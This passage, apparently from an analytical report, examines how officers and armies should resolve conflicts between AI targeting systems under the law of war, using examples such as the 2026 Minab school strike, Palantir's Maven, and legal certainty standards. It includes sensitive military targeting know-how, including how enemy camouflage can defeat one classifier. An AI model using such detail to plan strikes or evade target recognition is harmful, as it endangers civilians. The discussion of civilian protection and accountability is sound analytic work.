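However, Article 57 prevents the officer from avoiding doubt by consulting only one system. Suppose the probability that the target is military is initially 50%, and A's verdict of "military" raises it to 90%. If B then answers "civilian", it falls back to 50%. An officer who has time to ask B but declines in order to keep the 90% has hardly done everything feasible to verify the target.

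Asking both systems may not be enough either. Sari cites a Danish military manual that says it is preferable to have several independent types of intelligence. If A and B analyze the same video, they provide only one type, so the officer should also look for another, such as a radio intercept or a patrol's report.

### How certain must the attacker be?

States disagree about how much doubt forbids an attack. Sari collects their standards, and the table applies them to three versions of the vehicle example. In all three, systems A and B disagree and their verdicts cancel out. In the first, the officer has no other evidence, so the probability that the vehicle is a military target is 50%. In the second, the officer's independent reading of the footage raises it to 70%. In the third, a patrol saw the vehicle launch a rocket, so the probability is 97%.

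| Standard | 50% | 70% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even slight doubt requires more information (Red Cross commentary on the treaty) | Keep checking | Keep checking | Probably keep checking |
| No "substantial doubt" (UK) | Hold fire | Probably hold fire | May attack |
| More likely than not (Norway) | Hold fire | May attack | May attack |
| Reasonable certainty (France, Spain) | Hold fire | Probably hold fire | May attack |
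| Honest, good-faith belief (US) | Hold fire | Unclear | May attack |
| Varies with the stakes (Sari) | Usually hold fire | Depends on the stakes | Usually may attack |

Only Norway's standard translates directly into a number, so the other rows are interpretations. They suggest that the choice of standard matters most in the middle column. When two equally reliable systems conflict and the officer has no other information, every national standard in the table points toward holding fire.

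A rule that any substantial doubt forbids an attack gives civilians the most protection and fits the treaty's presumptions, but "substantial" is hard to define. Most experts reject the stricter version, under which slight doubt is enough, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. A conflict between systems also doesn't always amount to substantial doubt. In the patrol case, for example, the officer knows of a rocket launch that B may not have seen.

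Courts have tended to ask what a reasonable commander could have believed. Sari cites the appeal judgment against Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, in which the test was whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. The Lieber Institute article describes a similar standard, under which attackers must make a reasonable, good-faith assessment of the information they have or should have, but need not be absolutely certain.

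If the army's own tests show that A is often wrong about partly hidden vehicles, a reasonable commander would know this before following A's verdict on one, so the officer should have known it too. After the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, an international tribunal rejected the claim that enemy forces might have been there, because it found no credible intelligence to support it. An officer who relies on A has more evidence than that, but would still have to explain why they set aside B's opposite verdict. The standard is harder to use before an attack, because it doesn't specify how much certainty a reasonable commander would want.

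Sari thinks the search for a single threshold is misguided because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk posed by a mistake, much as in the formula for deciding when to act. On this view, 70% certainty might be enough to attack an apparently empty vehicle about to fire rockets at a town, but not to attack a possible supply truck that could instead be a bus full of passengers.

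Attackers may exaggerate the military advantage, and high stakes could push the required certainty very low. If letting a rocket launcher escape were four times worse than destroying a civilian vehicle, the formula would allow an attack whenever the probability that the vehicle is a launcher exceeds 20%. Attacking a vehicle that is probably civilian is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. A more defensible version would let high risks to civilians raise the required certainty, but would never let military advantage lower it below some minimum, such as Norway's "more likely than not".

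### Changing the conditions of the attack

The Lieber Institute article describes a hypothetical drone that recognizes 99% of armored vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. If the drone encounters only these two kinds of vehicle, in equal numbers, about 91% of the vehicles it selects are armored. If there are ten buses for every armored vehicle, only about half are. Whether the drone meets Norway's standard could therefore depend on the mix of vehicles where it is used.

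The article suggests launching the drone at night, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, and using a smaller warhead in towns. Staying away from schools makes mistakes rarer because the drone encounters fewer school buses. Flying at night mainly makes mistakes less deadly, because the buses are probably empty. An empty school bus is still a civilian object, so precautions that make mistakes less deadly don't remove the duty to verify the target. They help more if the required certainty varies with the stakes.

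The officer can use the same distinction when A and B conflict. Moving a drone to get a clearer view may resolve the doubt about the vehicle, while switching to a smaller bomb would only limit the damage from a mistaken attack.

### When the systems agree on the target but not on the harm

Suppose systems A and B both identify a vehicle as a rocket launcher. The vehicle is beside a house where ten civilians live, and a strike would kill everyone at home. A assigns a 20% probability to all ten being home and an 80% probability to the house being empty, so its expected civilian death toll is two. B assigns a 100% probability to all ten being home, so its expected toll is ten. A classifies the strike as proportionate and B as disproportionate.

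The officer has to apply Article 51, which requires predicting the harm and judging whether it would be excessive. The presumptions in Articles 50 and 52 don't settle this disagreement, because they concern whether people and objects are civilian, and nobody doubts that the residents are.

Suppose the responsible commander has decided that destroying this launcher could justify at most five expected civilian deaths. The strike is then acceptable on A's estimate and excessive on B's. An officer who trusts both estimates equally would put the chance that the family is at home at 60% and expect six deaths, which is over the limit. The disagreement matters here only because the limit falls between the two estimates. The strike would be excessive on both if the limit were one death, and acceptable on both if it were fifteen.

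Better evidence, such as a thermal camera's view of the house, can improve the predictions, but it can't show whether the limit should be one, five or fifteen, because that is a value judgment.

The estimates can contain value judgments too. The strike will kill either nobody or ten people, so A's figure of two is an average that can't occur. Someone who considers a 20% chance of killing a whole family worse than the certain loss of two people could reject the strike even on A's estimate. Systems may also differ on whether to count injuries, damage to the house, or deaths weeks later because the strike cut off the water supply, in which case the figures of two and ten might measure different things.

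The officer should therefore ask both systems for the chance that people are at home, the likely deaths and injuries, and the expected military gain, instead of a single verdict on proportionality. Their answers may also reveal a better option, such as using a smaller weapon that spares the house or waiting until the launcher drives away. Article 57 could require either option if it is feasible, and the two systems might agree that such a strike would be acceptable.

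These judgments are harder for an autonomous weapon, which selects its own target after launch. Sari argues that nobody can finish assessing proportionality before the weapon has chosen a specific target, because the harm depends on what is around that target. The weapon would have to send information back to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack whenever it detected a risk to civilians. Sari thinks current AI cannot make the value judgments that the second option requires. The third option is the easiest to program when two estimates conflict, since the weapon could act on the higher estimate of risk, but it would rule out many attacks that the law permits.

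### The duty to reduce uncertainty

*Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa, 2022) argues that armed forces have a moral duty to improve poor information before the officer acts on it, even if the officer could act reasonably without the improvement. It uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between what is right given the evidence and what is right given the facts.

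Suppose a commander expects one plan to kill ten civilians and another to kill a hundred. The goal would justify ten deaths but not a hundred, so the commander chooses the first plan. For reasons nobody could have foreseen, it kills a hundred, while the second would have killed ten. The choice was permissible given the evidence but wrong given the facts. The first judgment helps us decide whether to blame the commander, and the second helps us describe what happened to the victims.

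Chapa's main point is that commanders who want to act proportionately will cause less harm if they can predict it better. Armed forces have reduced uncertainty before. In the Second World War, half the bombs on a typical American raid fell more than about 1,200 feet from the target, and better guidance later cut such errors to a few feet. Chapa thinks armed forces should likewise reduce the uncertainty that AI introduces, by making systems easier to explain and by teaching commanders how they work. Commanders need this teaching as well as practice, because someone can become skilled at using a neural network without learning to recognize when it is likely to fail.

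Much of this duty arises long before A and B disagree, when the army can still test both systems on the same vehicles and train officers to use the results. Chapa doesn't test whether teaching commanders about neural networks improves their predictions. Such general knowledge also wouldn't tell the officer whether A or B is right about a half-hidden vehicle, but a record of the systems' past disagreements over such vehicles might.

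The legal duty has limits. Commanders deciding what is feasible may consider the danger to troops sent to gather more information and the other demands on reconnaissance aircraft. An army therefore doesn't have to endanger a patrol to settle every disagreement between A and B.

### What justifies believing a reliable machine

Devitt (2020) asks in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* when a weapon, or the person using it, knows enough to act. One answer is reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People can reasonably trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, and on this theory they could trust an opaque AI system in the same way.

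On this theory, A's good overall record could justify believing its verdict if the officer had no access to B, but not once B contradicts it, because A is right in only about half of the cases where the two disagree.

Devitt also describes how a usually reliable source can be right by luck. An enemy hacks a tank's data feed and inserts a fake warning that civilians are walking past the target. By coincidence, civilians really are there. The soldier's belief is true and seems justified, but the soldier would have believed it even if no civilians had been there. A second system with a separate feed could reveal this kind of deception by contradicting the first, which is a reason to investigate a conflict before discarding either verdict.

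Devitt proposes different standards for different kinds of drone action. A drone could navigate using probabilities, but lethal force would require "reflective knowledge", which includes understanding how a belief was formed and what supports it. A drone that normally confirms targets through its own camera, an operator and other intelligence may have to withdraw if it loses contact with the operator and the other intelligence. By the same reasoning, a drone whose two systems disagree could keep filming a suspected target but should not fire until the operator understands the disagreement well enough to resolve it.

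This is a sensible way to separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, but knowledge is hard to apply as a test for firing. Nobody can know something false, so an officer can't be sure of meeting the standard without already being sure about the vehicle. In practice, the officer still has to decide what probability is high enough.

### May a machine make the judgment?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to machines. According to Sari, the ICRC reasons that machines can perform technical tasks, but that whether a person or object is a lawful target depends on context and values that a general target profile can't capture. The Lieber Institute article also states that the legal duties apply to people, who can't delegate them to machines.

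This objection is weaker when A and B only advise the officer, who makes the final decision. It is stronger if a third program automatically chooses between their verdicts, or if the officer approves whatever that program recommends.

Sari thinks the ICRC's position is too sweeping. A machine that compares sensor data with a target profile is already carrying out part of the legal duty to verify, so it is hard to separate technical tasks from legal ones. When someone launches a weapon that will find its own target, they don't yet have a specific vehicle to assess. If only people could make that assessment, every such weapon would be unlawful. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most states do. Sari would ask instead whether a machine can carry out each task to the standard the law demands of people.

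Even on Sari's view, the duty to do everything feasible requires people to verify a target themselves if they can feasibly do so more reliably than a machine can, other things being equal. Human verification is a natural step when A and B disagree, because there is no agreed machine verdict.

Defenders of military AI reply that people also make mistakes. Devitt notes that soldiers misjudge targets in the confusion of battle, and that better-informed machines might prevent some unjust deaths. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection from machines but not from people. It is useful to compare the errors officers make alone with those they make when they use both systems.

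Devitt nevertheless expects people to hold machines to a higher standard, because a single flaw could recur in thousands of copies. Accuracy isn't the only concern. Devitt recounts a story from Paul Scharre, a former US soldier, about an Afghan girl who herded goats around his sniper team while reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. The team didn't target her, although an autonomous weapon might legally have done so. More accurate identification wouldn't have changed the soldiers' decision, because they already knew what she was doing.

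### The 2026 United Nations talks

On September 4, 2026, a United Nations group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcripts, these include a description of such weapons, the application of existing law, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and rules on responsibility. The summary doesn't mention systems that contradict each other. In the transcripts, Turkey also put on record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards.

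The conference ended in Geneva on November 21. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), countries agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. The ICRC regretted the outcome and urged states to act on a resolution to negotiate an instrument, which 163 of them backed in October.

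The ICRC had set out its demands in August, in a *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It also supports requiring realistic testing and predictable, reliable target identification. The paper doesn't discuss disagreement between systems, but the restriction would prevent some of it within a weapon. Two systems could still disagree about whether a vehicle is a tank, though they would no longer have to decide whether a bus is carrying soldiers or has gone back to carrying civilians.

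Neither set of proposals would apply directly to the officer's situation. According to Sari, the experts' June 2026 draft excluded systems when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target. If A and B only advise an officer who makes that choice, they are decision support systems and do not meet the draft's description of an autonomous weapon. The same programs could meet it if an army installed them in a drone that chose its own targets.

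## How are conflicting machine assessments handled in military targeting?

An officer who asks whether a vehicle is military is usually working on one step of a longer process. As Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) explain in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, armed forces designate, identify, analyze, track, vet and approve targets, usually in a repeating cycle. Software can help with every step, so two systems can contradict each other about much more than the type of vehicle:

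| Step | What the officer needs to know | A possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is anything there? | A marks an object under the trees, B marks nothing |
| Identification | What is it? | A reports a rocket launcher, B a fuel truck |
| Location | Where exactly is it? | Their coordinates are 40 meters apart |
| Civilian harm | Who else would a strike hurt? | A expects no deaths, B expects ten |
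| Choice of weapon | What would destroy it with the least harm? | A recommends a small missile, B a large bomb |

Suppose A and B disagree in 10.8% of cases at each step, as two systems with 90% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.4 would on yes-or-no questions. If conflicts at different steps were independent, about 44% of targets would involve at least one conflict. The real share would probably be lower, because a vehicle that is hard to see tends to cause conflicts at several steps.

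The officer needs to know which step caused the conflict, because the remedy depends on it. Averaging two probabilities can make sense, but averaging two locations may direct the bomb at a house halfway between them.

AI systems can also advise on strategy, for example by comparing courses of action. Suppose A recommends bombing an air base and B recommends a warning. The government can try only one of these at that moment, so nobody will learn how the enemy would have reacted to the other. Later events may confirm some of the predictions behind the advice, but not enough to score both systems fully.

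### Advice to a person and decisions inside a weapon

Nadibaidze and colleagues think the long debate over autonomous weapons has overshadowed decision support systems, which only advise a person but may influence how armies fight more than the weapons do. They also warn against assuming that "support" systems support people, since some may weaken a person's role in the decision.

If A and B are advisory systems, the officer can notice the conflict and ask for another photograph. If both are inside a weapon, its programmers have to decide before launch what it will do when A and B disagree.

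*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses "last mile targeting", in which AI takes over the end of an attack, for instance after the weapon loses contact with its operator. Suppose an operator selects a rocket launcher, the connection fails, and the weapon's software then classifies the object in front of it as a bus. The software must either continue the attack based on the operator's earlier identification or break it off. Breaking off is the better default, because the operator can no longer check whether the weapon has found the right vehicle.

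Advisory software can also settle a disagreement between sources before anyone sees it. MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radar, acoustic detectors and social media. If radar suggests a launcher and a photograph suggests a truck, a platform of this kind could display a single best guess, and the officer would not know that the sources disagreed.

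According to Palantir, users of MetaConstellation can define conditions that trigger an automatic alert. An army could set an alert for when two sources contradict each other about a target. It should test the alerts before relying on them, since Wood and colleagues observe that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it.

### Which systems armed forces have used

In February 2024 the US military struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that machine learning had helped identify them, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. This was the military's first public acknowledgment that it had used AI to find targets for individual strikes. The algorithms came from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applies AI to intelligence.

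Palantir's Maven Smart System played a larger part in the 2026 war with Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon used it to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI helped staff process information quickly but people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

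Press reports go further than these statements. The Decoder, a technology news site, repeats earlier reports that Maven contained Anthropic's language model Claude and that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Much of the public evidence on Gaza and Ukraine comes from media and research reports. Nadibaidze and colleagues discuss Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that Israel reportedly used after the attacks of October 7, 2023. Wood and colleagues describe a facial recognition system that Clearview AI offered to Ukraine. The company claims to have collected 2 billion images from Russian social media, but the system's overall reliability is unclear.

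It is even harder to establish what AI contributed to a particular strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell which technologies a system contains, let alone what it did in a given case. Even for a strike on a school in Iran that is unusually well documented, the most important findings come from unnamed officials.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

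The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017, walls and new entrances separated the school from the military base, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. A 2018 satellite image showed painted walls and a soccer field. US intelligence analysts recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility in 2026.

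The US military therefore held conflicting evidence about the site for about seven years, but the people choosing targets apparently received only the evidence that favored an attack. They could also have found contrary evidence outside the military. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had maintained a website for years.

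The outdated listing went into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, the company reportedly changed the software to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed.

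These accounts establish that AI was part of the process, but not that it caused the strike. They don't show whether Maven ranked the school higher than a human planner with the same database would have. In March, unnamed sources told Semafor that people were responsible (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The later reports of overreliance on AI are compatible with this, since people were the ones relying on it.

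A United Nations fact-finding mission investigated separately and concluded that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify this adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. So the outdated listing may not have been the only reason for the attack. Anzalone reports in *UN Report* (2026) that the mission also rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighboring base had hit the school by accident. If the mission is right, the US hit the building it was aiming at but had misidentified it as a target.

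NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But the commercial image from 2018, which was even older, already showed a soccer field. Either the officials' imagery was older than reported, or it was less clear, or they missed what it showed.

Minab is relevant to conflicts between AI systems because it shows how contrary evidence can exist without reaching anyone who could act on it. None of these accounts, however, describes a second AI system that contradicted Maven.

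### When everyone relies on the same record

The site in Minab passed through several stages of human review. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* lists intelligence analysts, satellite image specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders among those involved. Semafor points out that reviewers with the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target. Their approvals would then be weaker confirmation than if each had judged the site independently.

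Two AI systems can agree because they rely on the same data, even if the data is wrong. Suppose an army's database lists 1,000 sites as military, but 20 of them have since become civilian. Systems A and B both take their classifications from the database, so they agree about all 1,000 sites and are wrong about the same 20. System C examines new satellite images instead. It recognizes 90% of the sites that have become civilian but mistakes 5% of the military sites for civilian ones.

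C will contradict A and B about 18 of the outdated entries and 49 of the correct ones. If the army follows the majority, it will attack all 18 civilian sites that C recognized. If it sends people to check the 67 disputed sites, fewer than 7% of the entries, it can remove those 18 from the list, but it would still attack the two civilian sites that C missed. Checking is clearly worthwhile even though C is wrong in 49 of the 67 conflicts.

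The officer should therefore ask where each verdict came from and how old the evidence is. A photograph from last week may deserve more weight than two verdicts that rely on the same entry from 2016.

Shared records matter more as targeting speeds up. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI can magnify old sources of error in war by spreading the effects of bad data faster and more widely. A wrong entry that might mislead one planner in a paper file can mislead every system that reads a shared database.

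### When mistakes stay hidden

An army needs to know the truth about past targets to learn which system to trust, but it often doesn't find out or doesn't publish what it finds. The US military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the school site, an official told the Associated Press. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that there was still no final public account more than 120 days later. By October the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but Pentagon officials planned to withhold their report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

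Sometimes the parties disagree about who attacked. The UN mission said the United States struck a sports center in the Iranian city of Lamerd, killing or injuring 22 civilians. US Central Command said its forces had launched no strikes into the city that day. An army that denies a strike is unlikely to record it as an error.

Missing feedback can make one of two equally reliable systems look much better than the other. Suppose A classifies 100 vehicles as military, B classifies the same 100 as civilian, and the army attacks them all. Fifty were civilian, but investigators discover only ten of these mistakes, and the army records the other 90 strikes as correct. According to these records, A was right 90 times and B only ten times, although each was right 50 times. An officer who consults them the next time the systems disagree will wrongly favor A.

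An army can reduce this bias by choosing a random sample of past disagreements between the systems and investigating each one equally thoroughly, whether or not anyone complained. The sample should include cases in which the officer held fire, where B's mistakes are most likely. Some vehicles will have disappeared and some sites will be in enemy territory, so investigators should record those cases as unknown instead of counting them as successes.

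The results can be useful to the army without being public, but outside scrutiny gives it a reason to look for mistakes it would rather not find. A defense bill in the US House would require the Pentagon to give the final Minab report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

### Too many targets and too little time

Before the attack on Iran, US forces reassessed and approved more than 1,000 potential targets within a few days. According to Berliner Zeitung, they would previously have had weeks or months to do this. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, but faster software doesn't give people more time to settle the conflicts it produces.

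If two systems disagreed about 10.8% of 1,000 targets, one specialist who spent an hour on each conflict would need nine 12-hour days. Having only one specialist is realistic for civilian-harm reviews, because the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike, and the rules didn't require it.

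An army can deal with the backlog by attacking the undisputed targets first. This would be hard during a battle, but many of the targets in Iran were fixed sites that planners had chosen in advance. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon special counsel, told Bloomberg that rushing to attack such targets is different from responding quickly in combat, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. An army that leaves a disputed building off the first day's list may lose some surprise, but it can usually still attack the building later.

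When a rocket launcher is about to fire, an officer may have only a minute to resolve a conflict between machine assessments, so an army should decide in advance which conflicts justify a delay and what to do about the others. If it treats every target as urgent, officers will have no time to resolve conflicts even when waiting would do little harm.

### When the enemy causes the conflict

In war, an opponent can try to make an AI system fail by using camouflage, decoys or false radio signals, and by exploiting that system's particular weaknesses. Most tests of AI systems include no such opponent. A system's past accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to its future accuracy.

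Deception also changes how well fixed rules work, even when it fools only one system. Suppose A and B each recognize 90% of rocket launchers, and an army attacks only if both identify one. The enemy then finds netting that hides 80% of its launchers from B. B now recognizes only 20%, so the army will attack at most 20%, however well A performs.

Accepting a "military" verdict from either system has the opposite weakness, because an enemy decoy needs to fool only one of them to make the army waste a missile. If the decoy stands near a village, the missile may also kill civilians.

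The officer can look for evidence that the same trick wouldn't affect. Netting that defeats a camera may not stop a patrol from seeing the launcher. A sudden increase in conflicts between A and B over the same kind of vehicle is also worth investigating, since the enemy may have learned to deceive one of them. Testers would then have to measure the accuracy of both systems again under the new conditions, because the old figures would no longer apply.

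### Choosing the system that says yes

An officer under pressure to find targets may be tempted to consult another system whenever the first classifies a vehicle as civilian. If each system wrongly classifies 10% of civilian vehicles as military, and their errors are independent, an officer who attacks after any "military" classification endangers 10% of civilian vehicles when using one system and 41% when willing to consult five. Correlated errors would make the increase smaller but wouldn't remove the temptation to consult more systems.

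This can happen without bad intentions. An officer who expects a launcher may assume that the system that didn't find one had a bad view, and may never ask whether the other system had one too. Wood and colleagues list two known tendencies that make this worse: automation bias (excessive trust in a machine's output) and action bias (a preference for acting over doing nothing).

The simplest protection is to decide which systems to consult before seeing any verdict, and to save every answer automatically, including answers to reworded questions. A reviewer can then see, for example, that an officer asked five times and got the answer "civilian" four times. If officers can delete inconvenient answers or consult a system outside the official software, the record will be misleading.

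Armies can make the same choice when they buy software. If a commander complains that B rejects too many targets, and the army replaces B with a more permissive system, officers will see fewer disagreements, even though identification may not have improved. An army should therefore test a replacement on known civilian objects as well as military ones, and have someone other than the commander who complained approve the change.

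### What a rule for conflicts would have to cover

Three common ways to handle conflicting intelligence are to require separate sources, set a minimum level of confidence, and refer the case to a senior officer. Each can fail as verification did at Minab.

Requiring separate sources works only if someone checks that they are separate. Two programs from different companies may display the same database entry in different formats. A useful rule would define a source by where the information originally came from and require a recent date for anything that can change, such as the use of a building.

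A minimum confidence threshold is useful only if the confidence figure accounts for every important source of error. Suppose a system's only evidence that a site is military is a database entry, and 5% of the sites listed as military in that database are now civilian. The system's confidence shouldn't exceed 95%. If it reports 99%, the site would pass a 98% threshold that it should fail.

Commanders and lawyers took part in approving the Minab site, but seniority doesn't enable a reviewer to correct errors in a database. A senior officer who receives a disputed case should therefore have the authority to order new imagery and to remove the target from the list until the imagery arrives.

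A rule should also cover conflicts between an AI system and an ordinary note written by a person. The most important warning about Minab apparently came from human analysts in 2019, and a rule that applied only when two AI systems disagreed wouldn't have covered it.

Somebody has to be responsible for finding the conflicts. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to do this, while Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with the company's contracts said that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. An army could prevent this mismatch by putting known contradictions into a test database and checking whether the software, or anybody using it, reports them.

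### Who is responsible for the decision

Several parties may contribute to a mistaken strike. One company develops an AI model, another builds it into a targeting platform, the armed forces supply the data, and a commander approves the attack. Each party's responsibility depends on what it controlled and knew.

Suppose B correctly classified a building as a school. If the officer never saw that classification because the company that built the platform hid it without telling the army, much of the responsibility belongs to the company. If the army asked for a screen that shows only one recommendation, the people who approved that design are more to blame. If the screen showed B's warning and the commander ignored it, the commander has to explain why.

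The two people familiar with Palantir's contracts considered the Trump administration primarily responsible for the quality of Maven's data in the Minab case. Lawfare also places the burden on the US military, arguing that it already has the tools to use AI responsibly but needs to commit to using them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

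The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In its view, the US knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. By that reasoning, if B classifies a target as civilian and the officer sees this, the classification is evidence that the officer knew about the risk. An officer who then attacks without checking will find it harder to call the result an innocent mistake.

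This could give armies a reason to avoid second systems, because a warning they never receive can't be used against them. But the mission also criticized the US for failing to update its intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective. If investigators treat failing to check as seriously as ignoring a warning, an army gains little by avoiding a second system.

Promises of human control leave these questions open. Admiral Cooper's assurance that people made the final decisions is consistent with officials' account of Minab, where people were involved throughout and the missiles still hit a school. The elements that UN experts agreed on in September 2026 also include control and human judgment. Neither statement specifies whether the person in control must see a conflict between two systems, how long they have to investigate it, or whether they may attack before it is resolved.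 An officer who sees only a merged recommendation can have full authority over the strike without knowing that the systems disagreed.
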